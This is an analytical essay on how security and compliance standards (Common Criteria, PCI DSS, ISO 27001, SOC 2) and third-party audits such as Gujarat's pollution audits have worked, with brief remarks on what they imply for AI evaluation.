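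The Common Criteria kept almost all of the Orange Book's strict requirements but made them optional. A maker may still formally verify a design, but under the original recognition arrangement, other members did not have to accept a certificate above EAL4. EAL4 roughly matched B1, the highest class that many makers had ever reached. This fits the expectation that requirements survive a merger more easily when most firms already meet them.

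### Windows 2000 and the payment terminals

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reported. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that this guaranteed little, because the evaluation used a protection profile that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile also applied to networks only if the whole network followed the same rules and had a single management, a condition quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) that the internet does not meet.

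METU's course page *Data Protection and Security* repeats the plain-English version from Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, which begins "Don't hook this to the internet, don't run email". Ten months after Microsoft's announcement, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in a Windows network service, infecting Windows 2000 among other systems. The infections did not contradict the certificate, because the evaluation had not covered that kind of attack.

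Shapiro also argued that EAL4 showed that a maker had done a lot of paperwork but showed nothing about the quality of the software. That goes a little too far, since EAL4 included an independent search for vulnerabilities and a look at part of the code. In a mailing list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation". He thought the standard's supporters modestly exaggerated how effective each level was because they feared that people would consider assurance impossibly difficult.

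The merger was only partly responsible for the weak assumptions. The profile was a rewrite of the Orange Book's class C2, and the Department of Defense had warned in 1985 that an evaluation did not approve a product for use in any particular setting. The Common Criteria added a way to assign a fairly high assurance level to modest requirements. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blogger who thought people misread Shapiro conceded that protection profiles were optional, took a lot of effort to write and had not caught on as their designers expected. An AI developer could similarly put a model through a demanding audit that assumes no user tries to bypass its safeguards.

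Payment terminals failed against attackers their makers should have expected. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson demonstrated attacks on two widely used models that had the card industry's security approval. They tapped the connection between the card and the terminal, on one model with little more than a paper clip, and recorded the card's details and PIN. British banks described some terminals as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, which sounded like certification but involved no public certificate or report that outsiders could check.

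In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace banking's certification standards back to the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Defense Department. They argue that departures from its recommendations help explain why nobody detected flaws in certified banking systems earlier. Incentives had also changed since the Ware Report, which was about military computers, whose owner would suffer from a careless approval. The maker of a card terminal pays the laboratory that evaluates it, and a cardholder may lose money if the approval is careless.

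The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the American programme in *Information Assurance* (2006). It recognised benefits but criticised the programme for having no metrics or evidence to show that evaluation made products more secure, according to Nextgov's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006). Auditors also found the process too slow. The lack of measurements meant that agencies had been buying evaluated products for years without knowing whether they were getting any security for the extra cost, though it does not show that evaluation failed.

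### Evidence from 5,356 certificates

Janovsky and colleagues later made some of the missing measurements. Their software collected records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched the products to the main US database of known vulnerabilities. It found matches for 362 products, about 7% of the total. In a manual check of 100 matched certificates, 89% of the product matches were correct.

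The true share is probably higher. Smartcard makers rarely report flaws to that database, so Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of most of the analysis. Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product was certified. The most common types of flaw were much the same as in open-source software.

They then tested whether stricter evaluation went with fewer or milder flaws, using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

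| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Control over changes to the product | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products with stricter evaluations had milder flaws on average but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between the overall evaluation level and the number of flaws was indistinguishable from zero. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, which somewhat overstates them. They also did not adjust for differences between products, and makers that seek high levels may be more careful anyway or may sell simpler devices. Still, these results are better evidence than the GAO had, and they count against the view that evaluation was only paperwork.

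The documents also show how a narrow scope can protect a certificate. In one evaluation of a network camera, the local network was treated as trusted on the grounds that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to it. Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 certificate updates issued after a vulnerability had become public. In several, the flaws were dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product, and the reasoning was left in a confidential report. Another contained instructions for users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off.

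A mistake in one certificate can also spread to others, because evaluators of a finished product often rely on an earlier certificate for one of its parts. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a code library for Infineon security chips that let attackers work out private keys. Software used to trace the flaw linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those. Some of these references may be harmless, but a missed flaw can spread widely when everyone accepts the same certificate. Estonia's identity cards also had the flaw. An official memo about it went to all EU members in June 2017, but the memo named other products, and Estonia's government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

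### The return to fixed requirements

Governments began to doubt the process well before these data existed. Lipner writes that from the late 1990s, independent researchers looking for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. By 2005 some national schemes were looking for alternatives. They eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit.

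The American scheme moved to detailed protection profiles, which specify the functions a type of product must have and the tests a laboratory must run on them. The scheme now accepts a product only if its maker claims exact conformity with an approved profile, so makers can no longer drop an awkward function or assume easier threats. In early 2014 the scheme also announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been central to the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test specific features instead.

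The members of the recognition arrangement revised it the same year. They no longer have to accept one another's certificates above EAL2, down from EAL4, unless the evaluation followed a "collaborative" protection profile, which experts from several countries write together. European countries kept a separate agreement that covers higher levels for smartcards and similar devices, where banks and passport authorities insist on them. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) found that the French, German and Dutch schemes had issued the most certificates. All three do a lot of smartcard work, so their lead does not appear to come from vendors seeking the most lenient certifier.

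The American change restored some substance to evaluation by again requiring products to have a fixed set of functions and pass specified tests. It also made checking easier by removing the most open-ended work, in which evaluators study a whole design for unlisted flaws. Lipner's account suggests that little was lost. The sec-certs figures give some reason to doubt this, since vulnerability assessment was among the requirements most closely associated with milder flaws. However, the figures combine certificates from before and after the change, so they cannot show which approach works better.

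Mutual recognition favours requirements that are easy to audit. A government is more comfortable accepting a foreign laboratory's result if its own laboratories would have reached the same one. That is much easier to ensure for a listed test than for an expert's search, whose result depends on the expert. The same pressure would apply to governments that agreed to accept one another's AI evaluations.

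The European Union has kept more of the open-ended work. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and is replacing the separate national schemes, which had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how capable an attacker the evaluators assume when they look for vulnerabilities. Makers may not certify their own products. They must also watch for new vulnerabilities after certification and analyse their effects, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate if a product no longer complies. That power is the closest the Common Criteria has come to a stop condition, though the scheme is voluntary, and a product without a certificate can stay on sale unless a law or a buyer requires one.

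## How payment-card, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 security standards consolidated

The Common Criteria apply to products. Companies that handle other people's data also follow security standards for their own operations, and these consolidated with much less help from governments. Five card brands merged their rules for shops, a British code of practice became an international management standard, and American accountants turned a financial audit report into a security report that software buyers ask for. All three are still widely used, but they differ greatly in how much they specify in advance.

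### One rulebook for five card brands

In 2004, a business that handled several brands of card could face a separate security programme for each. TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005) lists those of Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover. Visa had made its programme compulsory for shops, mail order and online sales in June 2001, according to HelpSystems' *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard (DSS)*, a software vendor's manual. In December 2004, Visa announced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a common text it had worked out with Mastercard. The standard incorporated Visa's requirements, and the other brands, including Japan's JCB, endorsed it.

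The brands competed for customers but had little reason to compete over security rules, since a thief who breaks into a shop's payment system gets every brand's card numbers at once. In 2006 the five founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain their shared standard. Its launch announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), promised common audit procedures and a single list of approved assessors, but each brand kept its own compliance programme and the power to punish non-compliance.

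The card brands enforce PCI DSS through contracts. A shop takes cards through a bank or processor that has agreed to the brands' rules, and the shop's contract with that company requires it to follow the standard. If the shop fails to comply, a brand can fine the bank, which normally passes the fine on to the shop. In the worst case, the shop can no longer take cards. Merchants with more than six million transactions a year on one brand's cards generally need a full annual assessment, while most small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

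Merchants pay for most of this but cannot veto the text. They can comment on drafts and elect advisers, but the founding card brands own and govern the PCI Security Standards Council equally. This fits the expectation that strict clauses survive when one side can impose them on the other.

Many of PCI DSS's twelve headings are familiar advice, such as installing a firewall, but the details are often specific. For example, a shop may not keep a card's printed security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. An assessor can check this by searching the shop's database for stored codes. The rule also addresses the danger directly, because nobody can steal a code from a database that does not hold it. A checklist can therefore be substantive, at least where someone knows which specific act to forbid.

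Passing an assessment still doesn't guarantee security. Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor, passed one in 2008, the same year thieves were collecting data on more than 100 million cards from its network. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in 2009, and Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. The assessor had missed the problem, but Heartland, which could have prevented it, still bore much of the cost.

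### What the compliance figures measure

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security assessments, produces the longest public series on PCI DSS compliance. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) counts a company as fully compliant if an assessor finds every required control in place at an interim check, some months before the final annual assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures mostly show how many had let a control lapse.

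| Year of assessment | Companies in full compliance | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Earlier compliance rates were even lower. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) puts compliance at 11.1% in 2013, up from 7.5% the year before. Verizon (2015) reported that nearly 80% of companies failed their interim check.

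The two measures in the table can move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of fully compliant companies fell by 23 percentage points, yet the average company came closer to full compliance. A company fails if it lacks a single control, and Verizon's *State of compliance* counts 252 control requirements in version 3.2.1. If a company had a 99% chance of having each one in place, independently of the rest, it would have an 8% chance of having them all. The low rates of full compliance therefore do not mean that most companies ignored the standard.

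The samples are also small. The 2020 figure comes from 173 reports, each covering 448 items. For 2022 and 2023 Verizon gives only the total number of items, which implies about 35 reports in 2022 and 65 in 2023 if each report again covered 448 items. The 14.3% for 2023 would then be about nine companies. Even if Verizon had drawn its samples at random, the true share could plausibly lie between 19% and 49% in 2022, and between 8% and 25% in 2023.

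The samples are also not random. The 2023 data come from clients of six assessment firms, and Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments they represent. Asia-Pacific companies rose from 9% of the sample in 2019 to 23% in 2020, when full compliance jumped by more than 15 percentage points, so some of that jump may reflect the change in the sample. Verizon suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted companies in 2023, which is plausible but hard to check.

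Differences between controls in the same year's sample are more informative.

| Control or heading | Companies with it fully in place, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Mask card numbers on display | 96.9% |
| Document firewall policies | 96.9% |
| Do not keep security codes and similar data after authorisation | 89.2% |
| Implement firewall and router configurations | 76.9% |
| Keep an inventory of the systems covered | 72.3% |
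| Test systems and networks regularly (a whole heading) | 47.6% |

Upkeep seems to matter more than whether a control is easy paperwork or a technical safeguard. The inventory ranks below masking, which a programmer can set up once, while somebody has to update the inventory whenever a machine arrives or leaves. Regular testing came last among the twelve headings in every year from 2014 to 2023, although it covers many controls, which makes a perfect score harder. AI developers may have the same difficulty with tests that they have to repeat for each new version of a model.

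Verizon's Chris Novak gives a related explanation in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Security Insights with EUCM Speaker Chris Novak*. He says many companies install each control separately, without understanding which risk it addresses or how it depends on the others. The controls then fail when the business changes. Verizon also found in 2017 that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated were fully compliant at the time, but interpreting that finding would require a comparison with companies that had no breach.

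### Letting a company design its own control

The Council published version 4 of PCI DSS in 2022, and it replaced version 3.2.1 in March 2024. This version lets a company depart from the listed controls if it meets the objectives behind them. For example, the standard's "defined approach" normally requires a password to have at least 12 characters and contain both letters and numbers. A company using the "customised approach" can protect passwords in another way, as long as an attacker cannot find them by repeated guessing.

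A company that chooses the customised approach must describe its control, analyse the risk, test the control and give the assessor the evidence. The assessor then designs suitable tests, because the standard does not supply any. Merchants who assess themselves by questionnaire may not use this approach, and nobody may use it to avoid the ban on storing security codes.

Older versions of the payment-card standard already allowed "compensating controls" if a technical or business obstacle prevented a company from following a rule exactly. About a quarter of the companies in Verizon's 2023 sample used at least one. A company can use a customised control even if no such obstacle exists.

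The objective is closer to what the card brands care about than a minimum password length is, and it should need less revision as technology changes. But assessors are more likely to disagree over whether a company has met it, which makes PCI DSS somewhat harder to audit. The standard still keeps the requirement, and companies that lack the expertise to design their own rule can follow the fixed one. This seems better than replacing the rule with a duty to have a password policy. Verizon judged in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether version 4 would improve security.

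Version 4 also shows how long it can take to update a checklist for a new attack. Criminals had begun tampering with the scripts, or small programs, that online shops load from other companies, to copy card details as customers typed them. One such attack on an airline in 2018 affected 380,000 transactions. PCI DSS did not require companies to list and authorise the scripts on their payment pages until the end of March 2025.

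Two months before that deadline, the Council dropped the requirement from the questionnaire for online shops that outsource their payment processing. These shops now have to confirm that their sites are not susceptible to script attacks, rather than put a specific safeguard in place. Many are probably too small to judge whether what they are confirming is true.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and the right to leave a control out

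In 1993 Britain's trade department and a group of large companies published a code of good security practice. The British Standards Institution turned it into a standard, BS 7799, in 1995 and added a second part in 1998 that auditors could use to certify companies. The code became an international standard in 2000 (now ISO/IEC 27002), and the second part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

The 1995 code marked ten of its controls as "key". The international version of 2000 instead offered a "starting point" of eight controls, which covered mostly the same topics but left out virus protection and checks that staff complied with the security policy. Virus protection, the only technical safeguard among the original ten, stayed in the full catalogue but lost its priority.

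ISO 27001's main rivals were national codes such as Germany's IT-Grundschutz, a large catalogue that prescribes safeguards in much more detail. Companies with customers in several countries had good reason to prefer one certificate that all their customers would recognise, which favoured ISO 27001. The German catalogue survived as an optional, more prescriptive route to ISO 27001 certification. Since 2006, Germany's information security agency has issued ISO 27001 certificates "on the basis of IT-Grundschutz".

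ISO 27001 auditors check whether a company has followed clause 6.1.3, which requires it to decide which controls it needs to address its risks and compare them with those in the standard's annex. The annex has listed 93 controls since the 2022 edition. The company must then write a "statement of applicability" that records the controls it needs, whether it has implemented them, and why it left out any in the annex. For instance, a company that writes no software can leave out secure coding.

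Suppose another company runs an old server that can no longer receive security updates. The company rates the risk as low, and the manager responsible for that risk accepts it in writing. An auditor will check that the company followed its own assessment method, that the right person approved the result and that the records match what staff do. A good auditor may also challenge a rating that makes no sense. But the standard doesn't limit how much risk the manager may accept, so the company can keep running the server and stay certified.

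The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, such as a single data centre. A customer who sees only the logo may assume the certificate covers the whole company, much as buyers could misread the certificate for Windows 2000.

This flexibility suits organisations as different as a hospital and a games studio, as Coglianese and Lazer's case for process requirements would suggest. It is largely why BS 7799 spread to many industries and countries. ISO/IEC 42001 carries the same flexibility over to AI risks.

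### SOC 2 and the customer's questionnaire

SOC 2 grew out of audits of outsourced services such as payroll. If a company pays its staff through an outside processor, its auditors need some assurance that the processor's figures are reliable. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued SAS 70, which set out how one auditor could examine the processor and report to the auditors of all its clients. The processor wrote its own control objectives, and the auditor checked those.

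Hosting and cloud companies later advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", though no such certification existed and a SAS 70 report did not have to cover the safety of customers' data. The accountants also offered two security seals with fixed criteria, SysTrust and WebTrust, but neither became nearly as popular.

In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with a family of reports called System and Organization Controls (SOC). SOC 1 kept the original purpose of supporting financial audits. SOC 2 combined SAS 70's detailed report with the fixed criteria behind the seals. This made the audit more substantive, because a company could no longer write all the objectives its auditor would test.

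The SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. A "type 1" report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, while a "type 2" report also covers how they worked over several months. The auditor gives an opinion and describes the tests and any failures. SOC 2 is an attestation, not a certification, and the AICPA has had to keep explaining this. *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* (2026), a Journal of Accountancy podcast, still lists why a SOC 2 report "is not a certification" among its lessons.

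Customers push suppliers to obtain the reports. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that some organisations use them to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier. A small software company may therefore need a report before it can sell to a large bank, and will want it quickly and cheaply.

The criteria leave a lot to judgement. Each comes with "points of focus", considerations that may apply, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every one. The AICPA was therefore able to revise these points in 2022 without making anything new compulsory, and it left the 2017 criteria unchanged, as AAFCPAs (2023) stressed to clients.

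### The dispute over report quality

Customers cannot easily see how much work an auditor did. Suppose a company created 1,000 staff accounts in a year, and 4% of them lacked the required approval. An auditor who samples 25 accounts has about a 36% chance of finding none of the unapproved ones, while one who samples 60 has about a 9% chance. Both could issue a clean opinion in good faith, and a customer who only asks whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report will treat the two reports alike.

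Accountants themselves warned in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026) that software vendors' promises of faster, cheaper reports threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Some of these vendors also have contracts with the auditors, and Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) explains that a contract can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the scope of the work, access to evidence or freedom to report failures. By June, Kelly (2026) was warning company directors in *Boardroom* about "audit mills".

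The AICPA has responded through peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the concern that some firms produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Because a single file would not reveal this, reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare several of a firm's engagements, often about five. If the work does not meet professional standards, the firm may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review completed engagements.

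The most prominent dispute concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve disputed the claims and said its clients' reports were similar because they used standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, later parted ways with it (UDLAP, *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*).

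None of this proves the accusations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats them as unproven and notes that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. The AICPA's instructions to its reviewers don't show how many reports are poor, but they are better evidence of a wider problem, since the AICPA has no obvious reason to exaggerate doubts about its own product.

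In October 2026 the AICPA proposed the first full revision of the SOC 2 criteria since 2017. The revision would merge overlapping criteria, remove some, and add requirements where the AICPA thinks more attention is needed (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA is also consulting on how companies should describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

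The draft mentions AI at length. New points of focus cover the monitoring of models, the manipulation of prompts, the poisoning of training data and the risks of automated decisions, among other topics. But if points of focus keep their present status, a company could pass without a control for each of them. AI safety would enter a widely used standard as a list of things to consider. (The AICPA also has a separate joint certification for AI systems, which Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports.)

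### A shared vocabulary without a certificate

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework spread without any audit of its own. President Obama ordered NIST to write it in 2013, after Congress failed to pass a cybersecurity law, and the first version came out a year later. It sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and version 2.0 added a sixth, govern, in 2024. Most users can adopt as much of it as they like, but US federal agencies have had to use it since 2017.

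NIST's Cybersecurity Framework listed desired outcomes and referred readers to the matching parts of ISO/IEC 27001 and other texts, so companies could keep their existing standards. This meant it could serve as a common language for people who followed different rules, such as an engineer and a board member, or a bank and its supplier. The AI Risk Management Framework is similar, and in both cases we can learn little from the framework's popularity about what its users do.

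The four texts differ, for example, in how they apply to a company that still hasn't installed a fix for a critical software flaw 60 days after the software maker released it.

| Text | What it requires | Likely result after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS version 4 | Install fixes for critical flaws within one month | Failure, unless the company has an accepted alternative |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Learn of flaws, evaluate exposure, take appropriate measures | Possibly a pass, if a documented decision justifies the delay |
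| SOC 2 | Have procedures to identify newly discovered vulnerabilities | Depends on the company's own controls; if it promised 30 days, the auditor should report a failure |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Maintain software in proportion to risk | No result, because nobody has to check |

All four texts cover software flaws, and a crosswalk could accurately match them, but only PCI DSS sets a deadline that the company did not choose. That deadline is also the easiest of the four requirements to audit. A preference for auditable rules would therefore have favoured PCI DSS, the strictest text, so it cannot explain why companies outside the card business mostly follow looser ones.

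### Losses, penalties and revisions

| | PCI DSS | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Card brands' separate programmes | National codes and catalogues | SAS 70 reports and two security seals |
| What ended the contest | A deal among brands that control access to card payments | ISO's adoption and demand for a certificate valid abroad | The AICPA's replacement of SAS 70 and pressure from customers |
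| Features kept | Visa's requirements, many of them specific | A management process and a catalogue to choose from | SAS 70's detailed report and the seals' criteria |
| Who bears the loss from a breach | Largely banks and merchants | The company, its customers and the people whose data leak | The same groups |
| Penalty for failing | Fines, or no more card payments | Loss of the certificate | A critical report and perhaps lost sales |
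| Revision of the main text | Every few years, with smaller updates between | 2013 and 2022 | 2017, with the next proposed for 2027 |

Auditable rules remained strict where the organisations that suffered losses could also punish those that caused them. Banks that issue cards lose money to fraud, and they belong to the networks that set the penalties. When a software company leaks a customer's data, the customer usually can't punish it. The customer may never have seen the company's SOC 2 report, and the company hired the auditor who wrote it. As the economic models predict, certifiers have little reason to be strict if buyers give all reports equal credit.

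Specific rules also need someone to keep them current. In April 2015, version 3.1 of PCI DSS stopped accepting SSL, an old method of encrypting web traffic, because researchers had found serious flaws in it. The Council first gave companies until June 2016 to stop using SSL, then extended the deadline by two years. ISO/IEC 27001 needed no amendment because it does not name an encryption method. A detailed AI standard would need the same maintenance, probably more often, and its maintainers would face the same requests for extra time.

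It is hard to say which of these conditions mattered most, because PCI DSS has checkable rules, sponsors with money at stake, heavy penalties and frequent revisions all at once. All three standards also survived, so their histories leave out attempts that failed. Card security has another advantage that AI safety mostly lacks, because banks can often trace stolen cards to the shop where their owners had all used them. A developer that takes too large a risk with an AI system may see no sign of it for years.

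Researchers could isolate the effect of a full annual assessment by comparing merchants just above and just below six million transactions a year. Both groups follow the same standard and face the same kinds of fines, but the larger merchants generally have to undergo the assessment. If the larger merchants kept more of their controls in place, the assessment would be a likely reason.

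## Statistical studies and field experiments on audited standards

The histories of security standards don't show whether passing an audit made companies behave any better. Researchers have studied this more directly for pollution, factory conditions and computer security. They have examined whether auditors report what they find, and whether companies that pass an audit perform better than they otherwise would have. A standard needs both honest auditors and rules that improve companies' performance.

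### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The scheme looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and an auditor could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

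But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new audit rules for two years, with no change to the pollution limits. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit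 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The percentages below are calculated from the study's regression estimates and cover all the main pollutants.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | Gap |
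|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors could easily satisfy the regulator by inventing readings just below the limit. For fine dust from boilers, they reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Rechecks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

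Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The same firms were more honest when their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant and when someone might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports this as a 28% reduction. The estimate is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends a good deal on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings. Most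 of the reduction was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Honest audits changed behaviour where plants expected a penalty, and they had the largest effect on the most careless companies, as the multitask model suggested.

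Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they could not separate the effect of each part. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also point out that two years may be too short to see whether the engineers doing the rechecks would start colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300 from cleaner air and water.

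In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials a choice. This shows that a regulator can continue such a reform after the researchers leave, though J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate audit reports have been since then.

The Gujarat limits were substantive and unusually easy to audit, since two competent engineers with the same equipment should get much the same reading. Auditors still misreported the readings on a large scale. Writing auditable requirements into a standard is therefore not enough if companies can choose a lenient auditor.

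### What makes factory auditors report violations

Large brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 of these audits, conducted by one of the world's largest supply-chain auditing companies at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares different audits of the same factory, which controls for anything about the factory that stayed constant, such as its industry.

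The average audit reported 6.5 violations, but the number depended partly on who did the audit and who paid for it.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more training course | 2% more |
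| The team is all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

Experience also helped, though each extra year helped less, and a graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

These figures are harder to interpret than Gujarat's because nobody rechecked the factories. A lower count could mean that auditors missed violations, ignored them or found a factory that had improved. Auditors found an average of 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. Managers may have fixed the problems, or they may have learned what auditors look for. But the auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so returning auditors are unlikely to have visited on better days by chance.

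The payment effect looks small next to the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat. The two studies measure different things, but the difference may also reflect who chose the auditor. The brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit still had little chance to shop around for an auditor. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their auditors. This suggests that an AI developer's power to replace its auditor may matter more than who pays the fee.

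### Careful firms, careless firms and selection bias

The plants in Gujarat did not choose their group, but most companies decide whether to seek a certificate. This creates selection bias, because certified companies may have differed from the others before certification. Careful firms may apply because they already meet most of the requirements, making the certificate look more effective than it is, while firms with poor records may apply to deflect criticism, making it look less effective. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this second pattern, known as adverse selection, alongside moral hazard, in which members reduce their efforts after joining.

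Both problems worried observers of Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical industry association created in 1989. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and public opinion of the industry was falling. All members of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, without setting an amount. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify their assessments, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

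King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the norm for its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. So were larger and better-known firms, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

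Membership did not seem to make firms cleaner. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about two. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even though non-members were improving faster.

None of the analyses showed a benefit from the programme, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it made members worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own average from 1990 to 1996, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. That comparison can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during those years, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully.

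King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members and could take its concerns to a government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a Tuck School of Business article, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or governments and often use third parties to check compliance.

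### Management standards with outside auditors

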